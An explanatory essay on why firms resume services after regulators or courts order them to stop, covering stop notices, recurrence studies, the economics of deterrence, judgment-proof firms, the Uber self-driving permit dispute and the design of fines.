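# Why firms resume services after being ordered to stop, and what deters them

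## Stop orders and the ways a service comes back

A stop order is a binding instruction from a regulator or court to stop offering a service, product or function, either temporarily or permanently. Health inspectors use such orders to close kitchens, and courts use them to end the sale of counterfeit goods. Regulators have recently issued them to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many firms obey, but some start again without permission. Most of the evidence on why they do so, and on what prevents it, comes from older fields of enforcement such as pollution, workplace safety, trucking and online crime.

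### Who issues a stop order, and how it differs from a fine

Statutes give regulators the power to issue stop orders. In the United Kingdom, ministers can use the *Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008* to let a regulator serve a "stop notice", which prohibits a person from carrying on an activity until they have taken the steps listed in the notice. The regulator must reasonably believe that the activity is causing serious harm, or a significant risk of it, to human health, the environment or the financial interests of consumers, and that the activity involves or is likely to involve an offence. The regulator can also serve a notice before the activity begins if it reasonably believes that the activity is likely to begin.

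The recipient can appeal and, in some cases, claim compensation for losses. The notice ends when the regulator issues a "completion certificate", which confirms that the recipient has taken the required steps. The recipient may apply for one at any time, and the regulator then has 14 days to decide. Disobeying the notice is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

A court can give the same sort of command in an injunction and punish disobedience as contempt of court. If a firm needs a licence to trade, the licensing body can instead suspend or revoke the licence, which makes any later trade unlawful.

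A fine penalizes a firm for something it has already done. On its own it does not forbid the next sale, so a firm with enough revenue can pay and carry on. A regulator can also attach a financial penalty to a stop order, often one that grows with each day of disobedience, usually up to a cap. The standard of proof can also differ. Under *Annex 1*, a policy paper for the Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator, officials must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that an offence has occurred before they impose a civil sanction such as a monetary penalty. For a stop notice, the Act requires only reasonable belief. According to the OECD, the agency also does not have to announce that it intends to issue a stop notice, so it can act quickly.

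In a warning, officials tell a firm that they think it is breaking the law and ask it to put things right. Ignoring a warning is not usually an offence, so officials have to take a further step to compel the firm to act. An enforcement undertaking is instead initiated by the firm, and the OECD defines it as an offender's voluntary offer to put right the effects of the offence. The Environment Agency accordingly lists undertakings separately from the sanctions it can impose, which include stop notices and monetary penalties.

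### Five outcomes

Suppose a health inspector finds rats in a café and orders the owner to stop serving food. The table lists what can happen next.

| Outcome | What happens to the service | The café |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting compliance | It ends and does not return | The owner gives up food and sells books |
| Reinstatement | It returns lawfully, after the authority lifts the order or the firm meets its conditions | The owner gets rid of the rats and the inspector lets the kitchen reopen |
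| Open defiance | It carries on or restarts under the same name, with the order still in force | The owner serves lunch the next day |
| Partial compliance | It changes, but the banned function survives | The owner shuts the dining room and cooks the same food for delivery |
| Re-entry | The same business returns under a new name, company, registration or web address | The owner sets up a new company and reopens the same kitchen under a new sign |

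Resumption means offering the stopped service again while the order is still in force. Open defiance is the obvious case, although an owner who never closed has not strictly resumed anything. Partial compliance is harder to judge because the firm has made a real change and may believe it has done enough. Re-entry under a new company is resumption in substance, but the new company can argue that the order names a different one. Some trucking firms return this way after losing their registration, as do some websites after a seizure.

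A related problem arises when a product is allowed back only in a corrected form but returns with the same fault. Researchers at the Cambridge Health Alliance tested 27 of the 274 dietary supplements recalled between 2009 and 2012, choosing from those still on sale months after their recall. Two-thirds of the 27 contained banned drugs (GBH, *Banned Drugs Still Turning Up in Weight Loss Supplements*, 2014), and 63% contained the same drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already identified (Long, *Researchers Find Banned Substances in Recalled Weight-Loss, Sports Supplements*, 2014). A product's return to the shelf is therefore poor evidence that its maker has fixed it, although these figures cover only products still on sale and do not show how many of the 274 came back with the same fault.

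A repeat violation is a new breach by a firm already sanctioned for breaking the same or a closely similar rule. If the café reopens with the inspector's approval and has rats again two years later, that is a repeat violation, not a resumption. The distinction matters because most of the available numbers are about repeat violations.

A provider is a company that develops an AI model or system and offers it to others. Redeployment means making a withdrawn model or function available again, with or without changes and with or without permission, so it covers both lawful reinstatement and resumption.

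### Deterrence and incapacitation

A sanction can change behaviour in several ways. Specific deterrence is its effect on the later conduct of the firm that received it, as when a café owner keeps the kitchen clean after a hygiene closure. General deterrence is its effect on other firms that learn of it, such as the café across the street. Incapacitation makes a violation impossible or much harder instead of penalising it, for example by cutting off the café's gas.

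In the standard economic model, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968, deterrence depends on the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the authority imposes and collects it. A £50,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of being collected is therefore an expected penalty of £5,000. An owner who cares only about money will reopen the café early if doing so would earn £8,000. Incapacitation works even on an owner who would gladly take that risk.

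### How often violations recur

Some of the most detailed evidence on recurrence comes from American factories. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, studied manufacturing plants in the 29 states where the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) carries out its own inspections. They chose 91 standards that inspectors often cite, such as those on machine guards and dust levels, and identified 23,499 inspections between 1992 and 2002 that had found a serious violation of at least one. They then checked whether inspectors cited the same plant under the same standard again in the following ten years, which they called a re-violation.

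OSHA's official figures make recurrence look rare. Inspectors cited 942,193 violations at manufacturing plants in these states between 1992 and 2012. They labelled only 1.5% of them "Repeat", meaning that the plant had broken the same standard within the previous three years (five years from 2008), and about 0.4% "failure to abate", meaning that the employer never fixed the original problem. In principle the two labels separate firms that stop and start again from firms that never stop, but they may not do so in practice. Two veteran OSHA administrators told Mendeloff and colleagues that inspectors may choose the Repeat label because it spares them from proving that the fault was there all along.

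The researchers' re-violation rates depend on which later inspections they counted. Across all later inspections, the median rate for a standard was 4.0%. But OSHA generally sends industrial hygienists to check health standards and safety specialists to check safety standards, so a safety specialist who reports no breach of a dust limit may not have measured the dust. When the researchers counted only health inspections for health standards and only safety inspections for safety standards, the median rose to 5.5%.

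Also restricting the count to programmed inspections, which OSHA schedules under its own targeting plan, raised the rate to 7.6%. Of these inspections, 71% are comprehensive, compared with 10% of those that follow a complaint. The narrower count nearly doubled the rate without any change in employers' behavior.

The official 1.5% and the researchers' 7.6% are not directly comparable, however, because the first is a share of all violations cited and the second is a share of later inspections. Neither is the proportion of plants that broke the same rule again at some point in the ten years. That proportion could well be higher than 7.6%, since each original citation was followed by 2.1 inspections on average, and each inspection was another chance to find a breach.

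Some standards had re-violation rates much higher than the median. Inspectors cited the general machine-guarding rule again in 35.9% of programmed safety inspections, and the dust exposure limit in 30.9% of programmed health inspections. The machine-guarding figure is probably inflated because the rule covers many kinds of machine, so a bad guard on a saw followed by a bad guard on a punch press counts as a re-violation. Overall, Mendeloff and colleagues concluded that employers stay in compliance in the great majority of cases. Older research by Gray and Jones similarly found that inspectors found only about half as many violations in a plant's second inspection as in its first.

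In programmed and complaint-driven safety inspections, plants that had paid more for the original violation had re-violation rates 20 to 30% higher than plants in the lowest penalty group. Rates were also higher for standards covering more serious hazards, where employers should have had more reason to comply. Mendeloff and colleagues suspect that inspectors look harder for violations that are dangerous or that drew a large penalty last time. But when the total penalty for all the other violations found at the first inspection was in the top fifth, roughly above $20,000, re-violation rates were 24 to 80% lower in three of the four main groups of inspections, with no effect in programmed safety inspections. This is consistent with specific deterrence once the total penalty is large enough, although the study was not an experiment and plants with large penalties may differ in other ways.

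Studies of other kinds of corporate offending suggest that average offending rates hide a small group of persistent offenders. In *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies with at least five years of data each, mostly from the United States, Europe and Australia. One of these, by Kluin and others (2025), covered 567 Dutch companies that handle large amounts of dangerous substances. About 11% of the companies committed a third of the violations recorded between 2007 and 2021. Simpson and colleagues (2025) examined 3,385 large American firms from 1996 to 2013 and put nearly 85% of them in a group that never or almost never offended. Only 2.9% were frequent offenders, and their offending declined over time.

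Several of the reviewed studies found that past violations predict future ones. The review is less conclusive about deterrence. Some studies found that changes in the law or certain types of sanction reduced reoffending, while others found little effect on environmental offences. Kluin and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on the offence, the agency, and the type and degree of punishment. They warn against drawing firm conclusions, because the studies cover different legal systems and some did not follow the same companies over time.

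### Why a repeat rate is a poor measure of success

Judging a regulator by how few of the firms it sanctions offend again has at least three problems.

The more a regulator inspects, the more repeat violations it detects. Suppose 100 firms receive a stop order and 20 resume. A regulator that visits ten of the firms at random will catch about two, and can report a repeat rate of 2% of all firms ordered to stop. A regulator that visits all 100 will report 20%. The more diligent regulator looks ten times worse, even though the firms behaved identically. In practice, as Kluin and colleagues point out, regulators also tend to return to firms where they found serious problems, and may uncover more violations on the second visit.

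The rate also falls when firms change identity. A company that dissolves and comes back under another name leaves a record with no repeat violations. Mendeloff and colleagues matched inspection records by name, address, industry, number of employees and other details. This should catch a misspelt name but could miss a business that had changed most of these details at once. Kluin and colleagues note that samples shrink over time as firms close, merge or get bought. Some of those firms may have reformed and some may still be breaking the rules elsewhere, but researchers often cannot tell which from the data.

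Finally, regulators sanction the worst firms they find, so a high repeat rate among sanctioned firms may reflect what those firms were like beforehand more than the effect of the sanction. In Simpson and Schell (2009), which the review includes, the result depended on the comparison. Companies with past OSHA violations had more later violations than other companies, but among the same companies over time, the number fell. Researchers cannot credit the whole fall to enforcement, because a firm caught in an unusually bad year will tend to look better the next year anyway. To isolate the effect of a sanction, they need to compare sanctioned firms with similar firms that were not sanctioned.

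### Measuring disobedience directly

Most studies measure repeat violations in general, and few measure disobedience of a stop order. *Marked non-compliance with deforestation embargoes in the Brazilian Amazon* (Silva, Vieira and colleagues, 2022) is one that does. IBAMA, Brazil's federal environmental agency, can embargo illegally cleared land, which bars the landowner from farming or grazing it so that the forest can grow back. The researchers sampled 1,289 of the 6,972 embargoes of sufficient size imposed between 2008 and 2017, and used satellite images from 2017 to 2019 to classify the land at the centre of each plot.

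Forest was recovering on only 13.1% of the embargoed plots, and the rest were still pasture or cropland. Older embargoes had worked no better than newer ones. Silva and colleagues blame weak monitoring, since inspectors seldom return to check.

This is a much better measure than a repeat rate, because satellites observe land whether or not an inspector visits. However, the study covers landowners, who cannot move their land or hide it by renaming it, and it does not separate those who never stopped from those who stopped and resumed. The result also depends on what counts as disobedience. Hodel, who maps cattle on embargoed land, reports that over a quarter of the embargoed areas studied in the state of Pará still contain cattle, which is a lot but far less than 86.9%. The two studies covered different areas, and part of the gap may come from plots that look like pasture but had no visible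 herd.

The closest evidence on online sales concerns warnings, which are weaker than stop orders. Apollonio, Dennehy and colleagues (2024), in *An Observational Study of Regulatory Violations Related to Online Tobacco Product Marketing*, checked retailers that had received FDA warning letters in 2020 and 2021. The letters gave them 15 days to stop selling particular products. At least three months later, 20 of the 47 retailers with active websites (43%) still listed one of those products for sale. Another 14 had blurred photographs, hidden labels or password-protected shops, so the researchers could not tell whether they did too. If all 14 did, the figure would be 72%. Ten other retailers had taken their websites down or made them inaccessible. They may have stopped selling the products or moved their sales somewhere the researchers could not see.

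## Finding out why a firm resumes

The 20 online tobacco retailers that kept listing products after an FDA warning may have had different reasons. One owner may have thought the sales were worth the risk, while another may have believed the FDA had misread the law. An official who wants the sales to end needs to know each owner's reason, because a remedy that works on one owner can be useless on another. A bigger fine, for example, does little to deter a shop that has no money to pay it.

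The table lists five causes of resumption. The signs are clues, not proof, and several causes can apply to the same firm.

| Cause | What an official might notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming pays | The firm has paid earlier fines promptly and carried on | Raise the expected penalty or take away the profits |
| Detection is unlikely | The service restarts quietly, at times or in places that inspectors rarely check | Inspect more often or monitor the service continuously |
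| The firm cannot comply | Its records show real attempts that keep failing | Clarify the order, offer technical help or keep the whole service shut until the fix works |
| The firm disputes the order's legality | It carries on openly and publishes its legal argument | Get a quick court ruling and keep the service shut in the meantime |
| The firm has little to lose | It has few assets, or its owners have closed and reopened companies before | Pursue the owners or cut off something the service needs |

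### When resuming pays

The usual starting point is Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders therefore differ from other people in their costs and benefits, but may have the same basic motivation.

Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as *pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*), where *Y* is the income from the offence, *p* is the probability of conviction, *f* is the punishment's monetary equivalent, and *U* is the value the offender places on a sum of money. If a firm cares only about its average profit, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*, the income minus the expected penalty.

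A firm that ignores a stop order earns money every day until someone catches it, so the comparison becomes:

**Resume if: daily gain × expected days until detection > fine × chance of collecting it**

Suppose a firm can earn 50,000 euros a day from a banned service, and the regulator has a 2% chance of detecting it each day. Detection takes 50 days on average, by which time the firm has made 2.5 million euros. The fine is 1 million euros and the regulator has a 60% chance of collecting it, so the expected penalty is 0.6 million. On average, the firm gains 1.9 million euros by resuming.

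If the regulator raised the daily chance of detection to 20%, detection would take five days on average and the firm's gain would fall to 0.25 million euros, well below the expected penalty. The firm would break even at a daily chance of about 8.3%. If the chance stayed at 2%, the fine would have to exceed about 4.2 million euros to deter the firm. Better collection alone would not be enough, because a 1 million euro fine, even if always collected, would be less than the 2.5 million euro gain.

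The same test works per day. The firm earns 50,000 euros a day and faces an expected penalty of 12,000 euros a day (2% × 60% × 1 million). Multiplying the chance of detection by ten therefore raises the expected penalty as much as multiplying the fine by ten.

Large fines appeal to governments because inspectors cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely heavily. But he also noted that people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in punishment, while people who dislike risk do the opposite. Early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States usually found that the chance of conviction had the larger effect, but these were mostly crimes by individuals, so the studies are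 weak evidence about firms.

### What the inequality leaves out

The time until detection can differ widely from the average. With a 2% daily chance of detection, the regulator would catch half of such firms within 35 days, but about 13% would still be running after 100 days. A cautious firm might refuse a gamble that pays on average, especially if a bad result would bankrupt it.

The inequality also leaves out every consequence of being caught except the fine. A firm may lose customers or its licence, and its managers may go to prison. On the other hand, the inequality assumes that a firm stops the service once it is caught, so it underestimates the earnings of a firm that keeps going.

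Daily profit may also be a poor measure of what a firm gains by resuming. A start-up that loses money every day could still want to resume, because the users it attracts now may be worth a great deal later.

Finally, the formula has no separate term for conscience. Becker put a person's willingness to break the law into a catch-all variable, along with influences such as the income available from legal work. He accepted that greater "law-abidingness" would reduce offending but did not estimate by how much.

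### When the firm cannot pay

A fine can only take what a firm has. Economists call a firm "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full amount it legally owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause an accident and become liable for $100,000. That person will treat the liability as if it were $30,000, because they cannot pay the other $70,000.

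In Shavell's model, someone with very few assets who must pay for any accident they cause takes no precautions, and precautions increase as assets grow. The problem can affect large firms too. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

The same limit applies to fines. Suppose the owners of the firm in the example above withdraw its profits as they come in, leaving 400,000 euros in the company. Raising the fine to 4.2 million euros would achieve nothing, because the company could never pay more than 400,000. Even a 20% daily chance of detection would not deter the firm, since it would gain 250,000 euros and face an expected penalty of 240,000.

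Regulators face the same problem in the "deterrence trap", a term associated with Coffee (1981), *No Soul To Damn*. A fine large enough to deter a firm may be more than the firm can pay. The required fine grows as detection becomes less likely, so even a firm with plenty of money can be unable to pay it. If the daily chance of detection in the example were 0.5%, the fine would have to exceed 16.7 million euros. A firm with 10 million euros left when it is fined could not pay that, but it could pay the 4.2 million needed at 2%.

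Being hard to catch and being unable to pay are different problems, and the difference matters when choosing a remedy. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, complain that earlier writers used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms, and propose separating them. More inspections will find a hidden firm, but they help against a company that cannot pay only if the inspectors can also shut the service down.

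Shavell considered several remedies, including compulsory liability insurance and a minimum level of assets for entering a risky business. Insurance, however, can make a firm less careful if the insurer cannot see what precautions it takes. Shavell (2005) also noted in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that asset requirements can keep out firms that have few assets but ought to be allowed to trade.

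Insurance is particularly unsuitable for stop orders. Shavell was writing about accidents, but a firm that resumes usually does so on purpose. He also noted that insurance contracts may be void if they cover conduct against public policy.

His other suggestions fit better. Courts can make shareholders or a parent company pay, which lawyers call "piercing the corporate veil", and prosecutors can threaten individuals with prison. These remedies reach owners who plan to abandon the company and start another, and who may care little about the company's own assets. Coffee likewise argued for punishing the individual decision-maker as well as the firm, and considered sanctions that incapacitate a company, such as court-supervised probation.

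### Do firms actually do this calculation?

In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan examined whether American firms respond to penalties as the profit account predicts. They chose eight cases in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced a penalty in the second half of 2000. In one, a vice-president of a Denver electroplating company was sentenced to 12 months in jail for letting metals flow into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years.

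The researchers then telephoned facilities in the same industry and state as each case and interviewed the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 of them, a response rate of 80%. Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry, but 89% could remember at least one fine against another company, and 63% said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. The most common response was to review environmental programmes (57%), while 32% had installed new equipment.

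Thornton and colleagues found that managers who estimated a higher combined chance of detection and a fine were no more likely to have acted than other managers, and neither were those who expected larger fines. This differs from what we would expect if firms weigh profits against penalties, since managers who think detection and fines are likely should then be the most willing to act.

Among those who guessed the fine in their own industry's case, 68% guessed about a tenth of the actual amount. A firm that used such a guess in the inequality would greatly underestimate its reason to stop.

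One measure of risk, the belief that penalties can lead to a plant's closure, did predict action. This could suggest that firms fear closure more than fines, but the result came mainly from the electroplaters and was not statistically significant without them.

Thornton and colleagues concluded that most firms already comply, partly out of a sense of duty and concern for their reputation. In their view, news of a penalty reminds these firms to check their own procedures and reassures them that competitors who cheat get caught. This is an interpretation, since the survey did not measure duty directly. The survey also relied on a single interview with each manager about their own firm, so it could not establish cause and effect.

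Other evidence suggests that compliance is less common than this account implies. Coglianese's *Building Better Compliance* describes an EPA exercise in which inspectors visited several hundred randomly chosen facilities and checked one important rule in each of three areas. About 35% were breaking the hazardous waste rule, and slightly more than 60% were breaking the water pollution rule. These figures make it hard to believe that good intentions are enough, though they do not refute the duty account, since some of these firms may have meant to comply and failed.

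Firms under a stop order are also atypical, because a regulator has usually already caught them doing something wrong. Thornton and colleagues themselves suspected that firms that knowingly break the law may respond to threats much as the classic theory predicts. The profit account could therefore fit many of the firms that resume, even if it fits most businesses poorly.

### When the firm cannot comply

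Some firms break rules they intend to follow. Thornton and colleagues describe how employees neglect company policy or misunderstand what the law requires. They also cite a survey of American environmental lawyers, who blamed violations mainly on the rules being numerous, complex and changeable, and much less on the cost of compliance. Lawyers who defend companies have some reason to blame the rules, but the survey also included public-sector lawyers.

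Almost any firm can obey a plain order to stop by switching off a service that it controls. Inability is a more plausible explanation when the order bans only one function, or allows the service to continue if the firm fixes a fault. The firm may then find that it cannot remove the banned part without losing the rest. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) mentions that Napster, a music-sharing service, went bankrupt after it gave up trying to comply with a preliminary injunction in a copyright case.

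A larger fine does not help if the firm is unable to comply. If the firm has misunderstood the order or lacks expertise, the regulator can explain what it wants or approve a specific method. If nobody knows how to remove the banned function, the regulator has to decide whether to tolerate it or keep the entire service shut.

Officials should ask for evidence before accepting this excuse, because a firm that finds compliance expensive has an incentive to call it impossible. Test results and engineering records can show whether the firm has really tried. Officials can also check whether competitors have solved the same problem.

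### When the firm disputes the order

Other firms carry on because they think the law is on their side, or because they want to change it. Barry and Pollman use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for going into a business whose plan relies heavily on changing the law. These companies often start in a legal grey area, or break the law, and try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond. If a regulator acts against them, they ask their users for political support.

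In 2015, Uber, the ride-hailing company, mobilized its New York users against a policy proposed by Mayor Bill de Blasio. It added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed users a 25-minute wait and directed them to a petition. Drivers and passengers sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan for the time being.

For a company like this, the inequality understates the gain from resuming, because each extra day can bring in users who later help fight the ban. People disagree about whether this is bad for democracy. Kang argues in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) that regulatory entrepreneurs create overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. This argument seems stronger for limits on taxi numbers than for safety rules, which often protect people who never chose to use the service.

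Uber had a dispute over a safety rule the following year. On 14 December 2016, it began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires for testing autonomous vehicles. The DMV wrote to Uber the same day that the service was illegal and had to stop until the company obtained a permit. It threatened to seek an injunction and noted that 20 other companies had permission to test a total of 130 vehicles. Quartz reprinted the letter in *California's DMV says Uber "must cease" operating its self-driving cars* (2016).

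Uber kept the cars on the road. Anthony Levandowski, who led its self-driving work, argued that California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. He told reporters that the rule "doesn't apply to us" because Uber's cars needed a person to monitor them, according to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016). The same day, *Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber* (Neri and Tigno, 2016), written by two lawyers in the state attorney general's office, demanded that Uber remove the cars immediately and again threatened an injunction.

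The standoff ended on 21 December, when the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars because they lacked the proper markings for test vehicles. This made it illegal to drive them on the state's roads, as Reed (2016) explained in *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*. The restriction applied whatever software the cars ran, so the DMV no longer had to win the argument about the word "autonomous".

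Uber said it had stopped because of the revocation, but KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that it was unclear whether the company had stopped before or after the revocation. The attorney general was also threatening to go to court, and criticism had grown after a video showed one of the cars running a red light. The revocation was probably decisive, but this case is not evidence that it would have worked alone.

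Uber's motive may not have been purely legal. The permit cost only $150 (The Daily Beast, 2017), so the fee can hardly have been the obstacle. But permit holders had to report every crash and every time a person took control during testing, and this information was public. *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (Thanawala, 2016) noted that operating without a permit arguably gave Uber a competitive advantage. Levandowski denied that the company was trying to avoid the disclosures.

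Regulators can probe a firm's motive by offering it an easy, lawful way to resume service and seeing whether it accepts. The California DMV promised to speed up Uber's permit application, but Uber initially said it did not plan to apply and took its cars to Arizona, where it began picking up passengers in February 2017. In March it accepted a California permit for two cars and 48 backup drivers (KQED, *Now, Was That So Hard?*, 2017).

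Uber's conduct in December counts here as open defiance because it had never stopped the service, while its return in March was lawful. California had ended the unpermitted service on its own roads but had no power to stop Uber from operating in Arizona, where one of the company's self-driving cars killed a woman in 2018. Uber received a new California permit in 2020, according to SFist (2020).

### When an appeal suspends the order

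A firm that disputes an order can also appeal, and in some legal systems the appeal suspends the order until the court or tribunal decides. The firm can lawfully continue its services during the suspension, so officials should check for one before they accuse the firm of resuming.

Whether an appeal suspends an order can vary even within one statute. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, which gives an employer a deadline for fixing a breach. A prohibition notice, which halts a dangerous activity, stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal suspends it.

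Automatic suspension protects a firm that might otherwise go bankrupt before it could overturn a mistaken order. But it also makes a hopeless appeal worth filing. If the firm in the earlier example could suspend its order for 270 days, it would earn 13.5 million euros without risking a fine for disobedience, over five times what it could expect to make by resuming illegally.

Legislators can reduce this incentive by keeping the order in force unless a judge suspends it. This is fairer if hearings are fast and firms that win are compensated. A judge who suspends the order can attach conditions, such as barring the firm from taking new customers or requiring it to set aside its profits until the case is over.

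## Setting the penalty

Raising the expected penalty can deter a firm that resumes services because doing so is profitable. The penalty can be charged once or for each day of disobedience, set as a fixed amount or a share of revenue, and kept the same or raised with each violation. It can fall on managers as well as the company. Researchers have studied some of these choices much more closely than others, and mostly for ordinary violations such as excess pollution. Their results therefore apply only indirectly to firms that disobey a stop order.

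### One sum or a sum for each day

A firm that has paid a single fine can keep ignoring a stop order at no further cost until the regulator fines it again. A daily penalty, such as the Dutch one over the chatbot Grok, grows each day the firm disobeys.

In the earlier example, a firm earns 50,000 euros a day from a banned service, and the regulator has a 60% chance of collecting any penalty. A daily penalty would have to exceed about 83,000 euros to make each further day unprofitable, because 60% of 83,000 is roughly 50,000.

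Deterrence also depends on when the penalty starts to run. If it runs only from the day the regulator catches the firm, the firm keeps everything it earned before then, which was 2.5 million euros on average in the example. If it runs from the first day of disobedience, the firm gains nothing by hiding for longer, because each extra day adds at least as much to the expected penalty as to the profit. This works only if the regulator eventually catches the firm and proves when it restarted, and the firm can pay the total. If the penalty is capped, further days add nothing to it once it reaches the cap.

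This argument rests on arithmetic, since none of the studies discussed below compared daily penalties with single fines. Some regulators get part of the same effect by making a single fine depend on how long the violation lasted. For example, the EPA bases air pollution fines on the gravity of the violation, which includes its duration, and on the economic benefit to the plant (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, *Escalation of Scrutiny*, 2018).

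### Fixed amounts and shares of revenue

A fixed fine that would ruin a small firm can be trivial for a large one. A company that earned 5 million euros a day from a banned service would earn back a 1 million euro fine in under five hours.

Fixed limits also go out of date. Until 2020, China's securities law capped fines for false disclosure at 600,000 yuan (about $87,000). *Financial statement fraud, recidivism and punishment* (Wang, Ashton and Jaafar, 2023) reports that the average fine for false accounts had reached 539,000 yuan by 2019. The regulator could therefore fine the worst cases only slightly more than the average one. A revision in 2020 raised the maximum to 10 million yuan.

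A fine set as a share of revenue grows with the firm, but revenue may not reflect what the firm gains by resuming. It understates the gain for a start-up that is still attracting users, while a conglomerate might face a very large fine over a minor product. The EPA instead estimates the firm's economic benefit, which is closer to what deterrence requires, but the firm usually holds the information needed for the estimate. As with daily penalties, the studies below do not directly compare these two methods.

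### What one more fine does

There is much better evidence on whether fines work at all. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) uses records from 1988 to 1996 on 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so the researchers could observe violations whether or not an inspector visited.

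The mills committed 423 violations, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, which ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000. For each fine, Shimshack and Ward used a statistical model to estimate how often mills in that state would have broken their limits without it. They concluded that one more fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds over the following year.

Almost all of this was general deterrence. The effect common to every mill in the state was a reduction of about 64%, and including the fined mill's own additional response only raised it to 67%. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to mills being unsure how strict their regulator is and learning from what happens to their neighbours. The effect seems to fade, since the estimated reduction in the second year was about 27% and not statistically significant.

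Regulators also took 44 formal actions that carried no fine, most commonly administrative orders, consent orders and notices of noncompliance. The researchers detected no effect on the mills that received them or on other mills, which suggests that a stop order without a penalty may not deter firms either. However, these actions concerned pollution limits and did not necessarily tell a mill to stop operating, and with so few of them, the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

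Twenty-four fines is also a small basis for such a large estimate. Regulators may impose fines after unusually bad periods, when violations would have fallen anyway. This explanation is less likely, though still possible, because Shimshack and Ward found that bad spells at a mill faded within about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation.

The amount of the fine seemed to matter less than whether there was one. In a separate version of the model, a 1% increase in the amount reduced violations by 0.11%, which implies that doubling a fine would cut them by only about 7%. The 7% is rough because the estimate partly reflects the difference between having a fine and having none.

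### Certainty against severity

Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, tried to directly compare the chance of a penalty with its size. They used 1995 to 2001 records from large American chemical plants and measured each plant's monthly discharge of suspended solids as a share of its legal limit.

The researchers measured enforcement in three ways. Two showed no significant effect of either certainty or severity. In the third, which the researchers preferred, each made the other more effective. When both were at the highest levels in the data, raising either one reduced pollution, and certainty had the larger effect. When enforcement was weak, raising one could be associated with more pollution. In 70% of the monthly observations, for example, a higher chance of sanctions against other plants was associated with higher discharges.

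This result appears in only one of three models, so we should be cautious about it. The plants also discharged, on average, less than a third of what their permits allowed, and for most of them polluting more meant staying within the limit by a smaller margin.

In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2012), the same researchers had already surveyed wastewater managers at 268 chemical plants. They asked whether each plant would spend $10,000 a year on better maintenance to cut the chance of a $10,000 fine from 10% to 1%. The maintenance would save an average of only $900 a year in fines, yet 87% of the managers said their plant would pay for it.

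The researchers then increased either the fine or its likelihood, and 97% chose maintenance in each case. They concluded that plants are equally sensitive to both. But a difference would be hard to detect when nearly everyone already complies.

### Does the experience of a fine change behaviour?

In Becker's model, a firm that already knows the odds should change its behaviour after a fine only if it now expects to be caught more often or punished more heavily. Earnhart and Friesen tested this in *Can Punishment Generate Specific Deterrence without Updating?* (2012), using the same survey. They told every manager that the plant had received a $10,000 fine at the end of the first year, then offered the same choice again with the same costs and odds.

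The share choosing maintenance rose from 87% to 92%. Of the 241 managers who answered both times, 20 switched to maintenance and seven switched away from it. Earnhart and Friesen call this "experiential deterrence". This may be because people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can remember an example, so a recent fine makes another seem more likely.

The effect is small, only 1.8 percentage points in a model that allowed for differences between plants. The survey had no comparison group that avoided the fine, so some managers may have changed their minds because they heard the question twice. Earnhart and Friesen do cite research on real behaviour, in which video-rental customers returned fewer films late after paying a late fee, even though the fee had not changed. But at the paper mills, the fined mill's additional response was too small to distinguish from zero.

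If experiential deterrence applies to stop orders, it favours fining the first resumption promptly over waiting to build a case for a larger fine.

### When a fine becomes a price

Fines can also make behaviour worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those centres roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week.

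One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them treat lateness as something they could buy. Economists call this crowding out, because the financial incentive displaces a moral one. Earnhart and Friesen offered the same explanation for the chemical plants where weak enforcement was associated with more pollution. Alternatively, parents may have feared something worse, such as losing their child's place, and then learned that the only penalty was a few dollars.

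The experiment is a poor model of a company under a stop order. The parents knew the teachers personally, and the fine was tiny and did not rise for repeated lateness. A company's managers may feel less guilt towards a regulator, which would leave less guilt for a fine to remove. In the paper-mill results, by contrast, violations fell after fines that were mostly modest.

Companies, however, can learn the price of disobedience from a fine. Suppose a firm stops because it fears prosecution or the loss of its licence, then resumes and is fined two days' profit. The firm and its competitors now know that they can afford to resume.

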